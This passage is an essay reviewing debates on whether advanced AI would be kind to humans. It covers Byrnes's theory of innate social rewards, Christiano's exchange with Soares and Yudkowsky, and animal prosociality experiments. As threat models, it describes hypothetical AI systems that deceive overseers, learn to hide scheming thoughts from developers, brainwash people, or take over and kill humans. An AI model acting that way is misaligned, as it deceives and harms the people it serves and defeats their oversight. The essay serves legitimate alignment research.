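This argument is better than the one from accidents. It concerns whether an AI's caring would be aimed correctly, rather than whether the AI would care at all. Its examples vary in strength. An AI that listened to people's objections would avoid some of the bad outcomes, such as holding people to old values against their will, and Christiano replies along these lines. Listening would help less if the AI had already shaped what people object to, or if people eagerly wished for things that would ruin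 them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if a young AI acquired a suitable concern for people, it probably wouldn't last once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. But an AI that cared about people would have a reason to protect that concern while revising its other goals, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed the love. Soares uses examples of reflection going wrong to argue that the outcome is sensitive to small differences between minds, and he concedes that each example is implausible on its own.

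## Byrnes: kindness comes from innate rewards that AI systems would lack

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, also expects very capable AI to be unkind by default, but his reason is more specific than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He thinks people care about one another because evolution built a few social rewards into the human brain. An AI that learned from rewards would have nothing similar unless its programmers added it. Soares used the origin of empathy only as an example, but Byrnes's argument depends on his account of the mechanism being roughly right. If it is, programmers might also be able to copy that mechanism.

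### A reward function in the brain

Byrnes regards the brain as a reinforcement learner. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides it into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns about the world from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that send out reward signals. Pain triggers a negative signal, eating when hungry triggers a positive one, and there are probably dozens more. People come to want whatever they were thinking about just before a reward arrived.

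A desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Byrnes therefore doubts that empathy could survive as a side effect of using the same machinery to model oneself and others. The brain would soon learn to tell another person's pain from its own, and the pain felt in sympathy would fade unless an innate reward kept it going.

But the genes can't directly specify a reward for "my friend is happy", because the brain learns the concept of a friend during life, and which neurons will represent it isn't fixed in advance. Byrnes uses spiders to explain how the brain gets around this. The brainstem can detect something skittering across the field of view and raise an alarm, but it can't detect a spider that someone says is behind you. Another circuit learns which thoughts usually accompany the alarm and can then trigger it. Believing that there is a spider nearby is therefore unpleasant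 even with your eyes closed. Byrnes thinks social rewards work the same way, so a thought can be enough to trigger them.

### Sympathy Reward

Suppose your friend Zoe comes in looking miserable. On Byrnes's hypothesis, roughly this happens:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving register another person.
2. For a fraction of a second, your brain stops attending to how your own body feels.
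3. Your concepts of feelings settle on whatever fits Zoe, which is misery.
4. A circuit has learned from your own life that this concept goes with displeasure, and it responds. Because the detectors have just fired, the hypothalamus treats the response as information about Zoe.
5. The hypothalamus turns that information into a reward or punishment for you.

The result also depends on whether your brain classes Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on your physiological arousal, which tracks how important the encounter seems. Byrnes uses diagrams, but the idea comes to something like this:

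reward = friendship × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

With made-up values of +1 for friendship, 0.5 for arousal and −0.8 for Zoe's pleasure, you get −0.4, so her misery hurts you. If she is an enemy (−1), you get +0.4 and enjoy it. If she is a friend but your arousal is only 0.1, you get −0.08 and hardly notice.

Byrnes calls the version for friends Sympathy Reward. It makes people want to relieve suffering, but *Social drives 1* (2025) points out that it also gives them a reason to look away. They can escape the discomfort by thinking about something else, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is doing fine or isn't really a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away.

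Sympathy can also be too strong. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that an AI with only the sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because it would want people to feel pleasure whether or not they had chosen it.

### Approval Reward

The same circuit responds especially strongly when someone looks you in the eye or turns to speak to you. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want Zoe to feel good about you, as well as to feel good in general. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward.

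In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses this reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire, even when nobody is watching. Thoughts alone can trigger it, so people can get a little of it by picturing how they would look to a friend or hero. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if many people did this 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing. He identifies the resulting pleasure as pride.

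He thinks it even shapes which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire reading will see the wish to read in bed as part of who they are, and blame restlessness when they go for a walk instead. Among friends who admire the outdoors, the same person would be proud of the walk and call the book an addiction.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. The robot loses no reward if it breaks a rule and she doesn't find out, so Byrnes expects it to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, and to deceive her whenever that works better.

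A person's reward depends partly on what they are thinking. Someone tempted to steal in secret may imagine what a friend would say and feel ashamed, even though the friend will never know. The robot's reward depends only on the behaviour its owner observes, and Byrnes says that nearly all reward functions in the research literature work this way. Programmers could try to build something closer to Approval Reward, but nobody knows how, and a company might not want to if it made the product less competitive.

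### What neuroscientists know and what Byrnes conjectures

Parts of this account are standard neuroscience. Dopamine signals behave much like the error signals in reinforcement learning, and the hypothalamus contains separate groups of cells for hunger and fullness that inhibit each other. Byrnes suggests that the brain handles friends and enemies in a similar way, but nobody has found the cells that would do this.

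Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his account than in others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he is surest of the division between learned and innate parts, the innate detectors, and the circuits that generalise from them, all of which he calls rock-solid in his own mind. He feels "pretty good" about the brief reading of other people's feelings. He describes the social circuit itself as speculative and oversimplified at best.

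The rat experiments Byrnes cites fit the hypothesis but can also be explained without it. Rats will release another rat from a restraint, though only if they are on friendly terms with it, and they will choose the arm of a maze that benefits a companion. Byrnes notes that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require it to read the other rat's feelings.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the prevailing theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing social rules, and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. Byrnes could accept much of this, since in his account of Approval Reward, culture determines which rules people follow. But if people also learn to care about approval, rather than being born with a reward for it, his argument loses its main support.

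The argument about AI requires only that humans have some innate social reward that AI training doesn't reproduce, whatever the exact circuit. Byrnes supports his version mostly by showing how much everyday behaviour it explains. That makes it attractive, but a hypothesis with several adjustable parts can explain that much without being true.

### Psychopathy as a test case

If kindness depends on innate rewards, some people should be born with weak ones and show little kindness even after an ordinary upbringing. Psychopathy looks like an example. People with this condition are callous and manipulative and feel little guilt, though many never commit a serious crime. Researchers estimate that about 1 per cent of adults have it when measured by the standard clinical assessment, and 4 or 5 per cent when looser measures are included. Twin studies attribute roughly half of the variation in psychopathic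 traits to genetic differences, and growing up in the same home usually seems to explain little of the rest.

Byrnes, who prefers the word "sociopathy", suggests that its root cause is low physiological arousal. In the formula above, arousal multiplies everything, so a person with very little of it would feel weak Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Hunger isn't multiplied this way, so such a person would still want food as much as anyone.

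He uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often appeal to pity. Most people dislike being pitied because they want others to admire them. For someone who doesn't care about admiration, pity is an effective way to get help and has no drawback.

Psychopathy supports Byrnes's argument in one important respect. People with psychopathy have human brains and grow up hearing the same stories and moral lessons as everyone else, and they can often say what a kind person would do. So even a human raised among humans can learn about kindness without becoming kind.

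It is less clear that a missing reward is the reason. Genes could, for example, reduce kindness by making people fearless, so that they learn less from punishment. Byrnes's hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it allows so many explanations for apparent counterexamples. Sociopaths often seek dominance, which he attributes to a different social drive that may be strong in some of them. One reader told him they had almost no guilt or concern for others but a very strong wish to be liked, which is hard to explain if one circuit produces both. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel guilt without recognising it, or might have learned to shut out other people's distress because it was so painful, and either could be true.

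Psychopathy is also a stronger warning about AI agents that learn about people while pursuing some other reward than about language models trained to write what people would write. A child who learns to predict the speech of kind people doesn't automatically speak that way, because predicting speech involves hearing and speaking involves moving the larynx. But a language model's prediction of the next word can directly become the next word it writes.

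### Planning or imitation

Byrnes relies on this difference in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where he debates a fictional optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. He uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it helps, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies.

The optimist objects that neither humans nor language models are ruthless, so it would be strange to expect a future AI to be. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect of a random object, but an AI that can found a company and run it for years is not random. Random actions would essentially never produce a successful company, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

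One is consequentialist planning, in which the AI wants the future to turn out a certain way and searches for actions that will bring it about. It will use any available means unless something rules them out. If its goal is for a person to be happy, it may find that drugging the person works best. If it is punished for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that researchers who worked with planning and reinforcement learning before language models became dominant saw this kind of behavior all the time. He doesn't object to ruthless planning in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

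The other explanation is imitation learning. Most humans aren't ruthless, so an AI that learns to do what they would do doesn't act ruthlessly either, whether or not it is kind inside. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way, from pretraining, and he grants that they are not ruthless by default.

Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks imitation can't produce superintelligence. If language models keep depending mainly on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that uses planning. If someone instead modifies language models to get far beyond human knowledge, that will also require the full power of planning. In his view, ruthlessness returns in both cases. He expects a new method, but says his argument hardly depends on which happens.

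When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things but won't lead to superintelligence. He added that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess, but not a proof. It also leaves room for mixtures, such as humans, who plan towards distant goals while caring about other people along the way.

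### The sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to defend the claim that imitation has a limit. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to live in, and leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have developed new sciences and technologies by the time the box is opened.

Humans have passed a test like this. People in 30,000 BC had roughly the same brains as people today, and their descendants invented writing, mathematics and industry without any training data from outside. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do the same.

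Byrnes doubts that it would be enough for the models to write down their discoveries and keep the notes in their context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. He imagines a model that was trained before anyone had invented linear algebra and has to learn the whole subject from its notes, including matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and many other concepts that depend on one another. He thinks the model would fail on any tricky question, and the box would contain centuries of new subjects like this.

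The alternative is to keep training the models on what they discover, which requires some way to choose the ideas worth learning. If the models learn whatever seems right to them, Byrnes expects their mistakes to compound until the process fails. He argues that preventing this requires some standard of success to check ideas against, and that this standard acts as an objective. The longer the box stays shut, the more the models are shaped by that objective rather than by the human writing they started with.

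As a made-up example of how fast this could happen, if each round of learning replaced 1 per cent of the influences on a model's behaviour, the original training would account for only about 0.7 per cent of them after 500 rounds (0.99^500).

The test is demanding, because an AI could transform the economy without passing it, as long as people kept supplying new data and checking the results. Byrnes replies that the market for AI that doesn't need people is worth quadrillions of dollars, so someone will eventually build it unless others stop them by force.

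### Objections and answers

Several commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* questioned whether imitation is as limited as Byrnes says. One pointed out that people plan when they invent things, but their social instincts keep that planning from being ruthless. The commenter asked why a model couldn't imitate this kind of planning too, including the instincts behind it, if it can imitate people well.

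Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but not the process that turned one into the other. If it read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, it would learn the subject and all the usual misconceptions, but not how to invent a subject that doesn't exist yet.

The commenter then suggested that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent things if they took very good notes. Byrnes thinks this is obviously wrong because an hour isn't long enough to absorb a large set of unfamiliar concepts, so nobody would get far enough to add to them. This disagreement is mainly about what language models will be able to do. If Byrnes is wrong about that, a model that imitates human inventors might keep their scruples as well as their methods.

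Another objection is that reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of training, so language models' abilities may no longer come mostly from imitation. Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 that play down its contribution, though the commenter doubted that such findings would stay relevant for long. Byrnes also says that what matters is whether reinforcement learning has diluted the effects of pretraining until they are irrelevant, not how much computing each stage uses.

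Asked what would change his mind, he described three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from random parameters by reinforcement learning alone and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a well-behaved model had been through so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He might be confused if a well-behaved model, after extensive reinforcement learning, solved problems that the pretrained model had essentially no chance of solving, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers.

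A more hopeful commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing character training as it learned. In the example with made-up numbers, if 5 per cent of every round went to character training, its share would approach 5 per cent and stay there, however long the box remained shut. The model could also check new lessons against its existing values, as people often do.

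This is a good answer to the claim that everything from the original training must wash out. But a small share of training may not decide what a model does when kindness and success conflict. It is also unclear what would keep the character training itself on course. An experiment in the box can show that a theory is false, but no test there would show as plainly that a model's idea of kindness has drifted. If Byrnes is right about the brain, innate rewards helped keep human kindness on course because they changed little while human knowledge grew.

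Another commenter argued from evolution that, among humans, real caring works better than pretence, which Soares concedes. The commenter added that pretending is hard work, and argued that developers could put AI under similar pressure.

Byrnes answers that a clever planner with a single selfish goal could copy any kind behaviour that was useful and drop it when it wasn't. He thinks evolution didn't build humans that way partly because it couldn't give them an explicit drive to have many grandchildren, and partly because they aren't good enough at long-term planning for this to have worked well. He also doesn't think pretending takes much thought. People easily switch between talking about a television character and talking about the actor, and he suspects that lying is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it. He expects that developers who could read an AI's thoughts would find it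 scheming, and that training against what they found would teach it to hide its thoughts better.

### Whether the human rewards would be enough

Byrnes thinks kindness and powerful planning can go together, because humans have both. He concludes that a way to combine them in AI probably exists, and he is looking for one. He says "probably" because human kindness might also require growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

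Even a faithful copy of the human rewards might fail in a mind much more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes argues both sides of this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it, so picturing this would not deter it. If it mainly wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it.

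People also take pride in living up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. Nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it, so this sort of pride doesn't give anyone a reason to seize power. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble despite having great power in Singapore for thirty years. But Lee still lived among people who could disapprove of him, and Byrnes was undecided for a long time about whether kindness needs at least an occasional real chance of getting caught.

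## Christiano and others: kindness may not be so rare

Paul Christiano argues that much less kindness than humans have would be enough to keep people alive, and that nobody has good reason to be nearly certain that an AI would lack even that much. He made this case in 2023, in the comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argues there that wishing all sorts of beings well is a human inheritance, which an AI would not adopt merely by being intelligent. Christiano doesn't dispute that, but he objects to a further idea he finds in Soares's and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI which took over would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

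In the same discussion, Christiano still estimated about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and he thinks a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody. His argument also doesn't cover any AI that is spiteful or strongly wants something incompatible with human survival.

### How little kindness is in dispute

Christiano measures a mind's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak beings get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively give much more than a millionth. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as roughly 90 per cent confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth.

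In a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, a millionth is $100 million and a trillionth is $100. Some animal charities each spend more than $100 million a year, so Christiano's estimate for humans looks safe. An AI that gave people a billionth of the Sun's light would give them twice what Earth gets now, and a trillionth would be a five-hundredth of what Earth gets. Christiano thinks that at a billionth, people wouldn't have to die. At a trillionth, he takes more seriously the possibility that an AI would only store records of people's brains and run them later.

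Several readers objected that humans are a discouraging example. People may spend a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. Christiano answered that people kill cows because they get something substantial from it, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect an AI to spare people who are seriously in its way.

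Another reader loathed factory farming and would have spent much of their own money to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. This case is more awkward for Christiano, because an AI with the same attitude towards people would treat them well while they lived but feel no need for there to be more.

### One kind species

Generalizing from humans to other minds can mislead when people ask about a trait only because they have it. For example, people might think to ask about art only because they like it, and then expect other minds to like it too. Christiano thinks kindness is different because humans would have reason to ask about it however they had turned out. Any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it, and an unkind species has as much reason as a kind one.

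A single example can count heavily against an extreme view. Suppose kindness is either common, found in half of all minds, or rare, found in 1 in 1,000. You start by favouring "rare" by 100 to 1, then examine one mind and find it is kind. This result is 500 times more likely if kindness is common, so the odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of "common".

Soares paraphrased the argument similarly. Having seen kindness arise once, you might give it about a 50 per cent chance of arising again. Pointing out how much depended on the details of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but it shouldn't lower it to 0.1 per cent.

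The calculation assumes that humans and AI systems come from the same pool of minds, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Also, a species has to cooperate on a large scale before it can build computers, so the species that get as far as asking this question may be kinder than most minds. This wouldn't affect an estimate of how kind aliens who build AI are, but it would make their kindness, like ours, poor evidence about the kindness of the AI they build.

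### Too small for selection to notice

Christiano argues that selection has almost no effect on kindness at these tiny levels. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, chance matters more than selection when a trait changes fitness by less than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size. Geneticists often put *N* at around 10,000 for human ancestors, which makes the threshold about 1 in 20,000. A habit that reduced an individual's fitness by a millionth would have an effect fifty times smaller than that, so selection could hardly act on it. Similarly, gradient descent exerts no pressure to remove a preference that never makes a model do worse in training.

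It would have no reason to create one either. Christiano concludes that the answer depends on the quirks of different kinds of mind and on inductive bias, which is the tendency of a learning process to find some solutions rather than others that would work equally well. He thinks everyone is guessing about this, and that these guesses are weaker evidence than the one example we have.

But sharing meat meant giving up valuable food, and selection presumably favoured the feelings that led people to do it. So the human example isn't one of kindness that affected fitness too little for selection to act on it. If a trace of kindness appears when a stronger motive extends to strangers and animals, then humans are evidence of what happens after strong selection for helping, but not of how often a trace appears without it.

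Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the genome's small capacity favoured crude, general feelings. Christiano replies that AI training has its own limitations, and nobody has shown that only one set of limitations leads to kindness. He adds that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet they care a little about them all. So the simplest version of the story, in which people help strangers because they can't tell them from kin, must be wrong.

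He also thinks that messy minds have more chances to be slightly kind. If a mind has *n* separate preferences, each with a chance *q* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 10 per cent for 100 preferences and 63 per cent for 1,000.

One commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would give an AI a trace of nearly everything human, including pleasure in an enemy's suffering or in having power over others. Christiano was only denying that an AI would be indifferent to people. He said he found it quite plausible that it would care about what happened to them in ways that conflicted with what they wanted.

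### The ten-factor calculation

Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a list of circumstances, such as religion and the rough way humans track kinship. Christiano counts about ten of them. Yudkowsky takes the length of the list as a sign that kindness is improbable, while Christiano thinks it makes kindness more likely.

Suppose there are ten such factors, each present in half of all minds and independent of the others. How common kindness is then depends on how many of them a mind needs:

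| Factors needed | Share of minds that are kind |
|---|---|
| All ten | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) |
| At least eight | 56 in 1,024 (5%) |
| At least five | 638 in 1,024 (62%) |
| At least one | 1,023 in 1,024 (99.9%) |

Requiring eight of the ten gives roughly the 5 per cent that Yudkowsky once suggested for aliens. Someone who agreed with him about every item on the list could still get almost any answer by changing how the items combine.

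Christiano thinks the factors that make a mind kind mostly add up. If a single factor with even odds decided everything, half of all minds would be completely kind and half not at all. With ten independent factors of this kind, each contributing a tenth, 89 per cent of minds would have between three tenths and seven tenths of full kindness. A longer list makes extreme results rarer, including a complete lack of kindness. Since nobody picked humans for being unusually kind, he would expect other species to have their own lists of factors.

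This depends on the factors being fairly common and independent. If each of the ten factors had only a 1 in 100 chance of turning up in AI training, the chance of getting at least one would be under 10 per cent. If they all came from a single cause, such as evolving as a social animal, a mind without that cause would lack them all. Christiano answers that AI training has factors of its own. Treating people well is usually a good strategy in training, people expect models to seem kind, and models learn to imitate humans, who are known to be kind. He could accept a chance of 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but says a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

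Evidence from biology partly supports both sides. Kin selection, reciprocity and reputation can each support some helping without the others, which fits the last row of the table. But that helping can be very narrow, as in long-tailed tits and vampire bats. Kindness to outsiders who can never reciprocate seems to require several factors at once, though nobody knows how many.

### What counts as respecting someone's preferences

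Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do it in the right way, or that humans care about other creatures the way Christiano describes.

Soares might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same money could set the fish on a path towards understanding friendship. Likewise, he guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave it alone. An AI that cared slightly about people might also find something close to what they want that it liked better, and spend its trillionth of resources on that. Even with a baby, it isn't clear whether satisfying its preferences includes letting it grow up.

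Christiano replied that most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated what they were doing. Respecting what others want normally includes letting them run their own lives. He thought that understanding this much would be enough to keep a helper from doing something the creatures considered as bad as murder. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien civilisation could just leave it alone.

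Soares was more worried about creatures whose preferences aren't consistent. They might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would never have agreed to, like a teenager with the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. But the exchange did make him slightly more inclined to think that a random unfriendly AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

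Christiano has the better argument about survival, since a helper doesn't need a correct theory of human preferences to notice that people object to being killed. Soares's examples are better evidence that survival might not be worth much.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected that caring about existing weak beings wouldn't last once a mind had thought hard enough about it. He compared it to religion. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that people now do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People today stopped thinking that "gods" described anything real, and they don't feel that they gave up a value. An AI might similarly conclude that "what this human wants" was a confused idea.

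The analogy is imperfect because people stopped sacrificing to the gods when they came to believe the gods didn't exist, while an AI that studied humans closely would find plenty of evidence that humans exist and object to things. The comparison works better for the vaguer parts of the idea, such as whether a person's real wishes are the ones they have now or the ones they would have after long reflection.

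### Christiano's concession

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid. If it had kept shaping them for long enough after they became clever, they would eventually have become less kind, because they could have worked out when kindness helped them and been kind only then. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI models as the models get smarter.

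He thinks this matters only if kindness puts a model at a disadvantage in training. But he agrees that a model trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability will stop being kind.

How fast this happens depends on how much the preference reduces performance. Suppose each round of training weakens a preference by the same fraction that the preference reduces performance. A preference that reduces performance by a thousandth would fall to about 0.005 per cent of its original strength after 10,000 rounds. One that reduces it by a trillionth would still have 99.9 per cent of its strength after a billion rounds. Real training is less regular, and it could accidentally remove a preference that barely affects performance while changing something else. Still, the example shows why Christiano can accept the argument about kindness that significantly reduces performance and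 keep his view about tiny amounts of kindness.

Yet sparing humanity may require a large sacrifice from an AI that has only just taken over. Earth's share of sunlight is trivial for an AI that has spread through the solar system, but an AI that has just taken over has hardly anything except Earth, where people live. As one commenter observed, the proportion of its resources that an AI would have to give up is highest at the very beginning. The AI could leave people alone until it had expanded elsewhere, and it would lose little by waiting. But a single AI in a secure position could wait more easily than one of many AI systems competing for the same resources.

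One reader came away thinking that the chance of evolved aliens being kind was somewhat above 5 per cent, but still thought AI was unlikely to be kind because of the argument Christiano had conceded.

### Contingent but common

Some readers sympathetic to shard theory took a position in between. One suggested that Soares should have called his essay "Niceness is contingent", because niceness occurs too often and reliably in nature to be unnatural. Another, who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts, agreed that friendliness won't happen by default but thought the history of human kindness mattered less than Soares supposed. Everything that history contributed is now present in the design of human brains, this reader argued, so developers could copy the relevant part without repeating the history. For example, if kindness depends on modelling others with the same circuits as oneself,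 developers can try to build AI that does this. The reader also expected machine learning to find this shortcut for modelling others fairly easily.

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, explains how that might happen. Brains receive simple reward signals but have to judge an enormous number of situations, most of them new. So they learn a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's internal description of it. If the descriptions of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are similar, the model will make similar predictions for both, and her pain will seem bad too. To prevent this completely, a brain would need separate versions of every concept for itself and for others, which Millidge estimates would take at least twice as much storage and data.

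As a toy example, suppose the description has two features, "pain" and "self". An animal learns from its own injuries that pain is worth −10. It has never seen a case with pain but without self, so when another animal is hurt, it predicts −10 again.

Millidge thinks evolution didn't have to select for this basic empathy, and that selection often reduced it, especially towards rivals and outsiders. He cites recordings of brain activity in Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents. Their brains at first responded to suffering on both sides, then damped the response to the other group and strengthened the response to their own. He expects a similar spillover in an AI only if it represents people's situations much as it represents its own. Training on human text might help with this, though running in a data centre rather than having a body might hinder it.

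Byrnes thinks the brain would soon unlearn this spillover, and in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) he argues this with an example about food. Tofu and feta look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. People learn how each one tastes and form separate opinions. In the same way, "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" are similar thoughts, but only the first is followed by a full stomach. In the toy example, the animal predicts −10 when a companion is hurt, but it feels no pain itself. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, its prediction will shrink to about −1.2 after twenty times. Byrnes grants that a baby might briefly like seeing someone else get a hug, but doubts that the effect could last long enough to explain why people submit to torture for one another.

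When Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on the original essay, Millidge replied that people often lose empathy with experience. Where empathy lasts, he thought another part of the brain might check whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy and add a real reward or punishment. This makes his theory much more like Byrnes's. Millidge also agreed that what an AI did with its first trace of empathy would depend on its rewards and training data. He sees the spillover as something developers could build on, not as a solution.

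In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala suggests that kindness builds on the ability to predict other people by simulating them. He says people do this constantly. Two people moving a table, for example, usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can guess what the other would prefer. Kindness would need only one extra component, which makes it pleasant to imagine the other person getting what they want. Sotala has no interest in the ball-jointed dolls that a friend of his collects, but he likes to think of her enjoying a new one.

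He accepts that evolution settled the complicated rules for when people feel this way and when they feel envy or fear instead, but the motive itself seems simple to him. An AI has to model people well to follow their instructions, so developers who build a useful assistant may already have most of what they need.

Nobody knows how to add the extra component reliably, and psychopathy shows that a mind can be skilled at simulation without it. A comment on Sotala's essay points out that an advanced AI will also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", so one could just as well propose adding a component that makes the AI value that, but nobody knows how to do that reliably either. Sotala also worries that an AI might become attached to the preferences of one person or a small group and impose them on everyone else.

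### Helping in other species

If Millidge is right, nearly all mammals should show some empathy. He cites experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive shocks, and refused to pull a lever for food when pulling it shocked another rat. These results fit his theory, though a rat might also stop pulling because it dislikes the noise the other one makes.

To test for generosity more directly, researchers often use a prosocial choice test. An animal chooses between two options and gets the same food either way, but one option also feeds a partner. According to *Task Differences and Prosociality*, an article about pet dogs, the results have been contradictory. When animals chose by pulling a bar, macaques and capuchin monkeys were generous but chimpanzees and tamarins were not. When they chose by handing over a token, chimpanzees, capuchins and possibly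 parrots were generous, though other researchers did not find this in chimpanzees and capuchins. The experiments also differed in how much training the animals had and whether they could see the food.

An animal may feed its partner without meaning to. In one experiment, one group of chimpanzees could release a box of food for a partner, while in a second group the same action prevented the partner from getting food. The chimpanzees performed the action regardless of its effect, so the researchers found no evidence that they were trying to help.

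*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) dealt with the differences in method by giving the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. Each animal stayed with its group and could deliver food to the others without getting any itself. The researchers recorded how often animals did this without being asked, a behavior they call proactive prosociality.

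The species differed widely. Golden-headed lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in the final regular session, while lion-tailed macaques delivered none in the last two sessions. The best predictor of generosity was allomaternal care, the care of infants by anyone other than the mother. The researchers compared it with brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting, several kinds of social bond and a few other traits, using a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with complexity. The next best predictor, the presence of pair bonds, scored 16 points worse, which is usually interpreted to mean that the data support it about 3,000 times less strongly. Species with larger brains tended to be slightly less generous.

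Three groups of kindergarten children, aged four to seven, came within one standard deviation of the result predicted from the other species. Burkart and colleagues conclude that humans became unusually cooperative when their ancestors began to share child care, which agrees with Hrdy's proposal.

The result is striking, but the sample is small because the researchers had to treat groups or species, not individuals, as data points. The animals with the most allomaternal care were marmosets and tamarins, which are closely related. The statistics allow for shared ancestry, but a few distantly related species that share infant care would have made the result more convincing.

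Later work supports the idea that generosity doesn't simply increase with evolutionary closeness to humans. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are and have a reputation for gentleness, yet *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that they failed a choice test and the group test. The paper also lists positive findings in rodents, dogs and their relatives, whales and dolphins, crows and their relatives, parrots and fish. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, suggest that similar pressures, such as shared infant care or foraging together, may have produced generosity separately in different lineages.

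Results for birds are also mixed. *Individual Goffin's cockatoos show flexible targeted helping* found that some birds gave a partner a tool it needed but could not reach. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that neither species was generous in a token test, although azure-winged magpies help to raise one another's chicks. *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?* states that nobody yet knows how common prosocial behaviour is among animals.

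These experiments support the claim that some willingness to help has evolved more than once. They are much weaker evidence of kindness as defined here. Most of the animals were helping familiar companions and gave up little or nothing to do so, and a tamarin that feeds its own group may still attack strangers.

The primate results also count against Christiano's idea that many small factors average out, which would make most species moderately generous. Some species helped in nearly every trial and others almost never did, as you would expect if one or two factors mattered far more than the rest.

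### What these animals have in common

Rats, parrots, tamarins and humans all live in groups and look after their young. Biologists often trace helping to these conditions, starting with parents who noticed when their offspring were in distress. If that is right, finding kindness in parrots as well as humans is evidence that social animals with dependent young become kind, but it adds little to what we know about AI, which has no young and didn't evolve in a group. Octopuses would be a better test because they are intelligent and mostly solitary, and they grow up without their parents. Evidence that they help one another would be more informative about AI than finding ten more helpful species of monkey.

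Parental care isn't enough to produce general kindness. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* noted that some territorial mammals don't show general empathy, even though every mammal mother feeds her young. In the primate experiments, kindness depended on whether animals other than the mother had to provide for infants. An individual in such a species does better if it notices what a small, helpless animal needs and supplies it without being asked.

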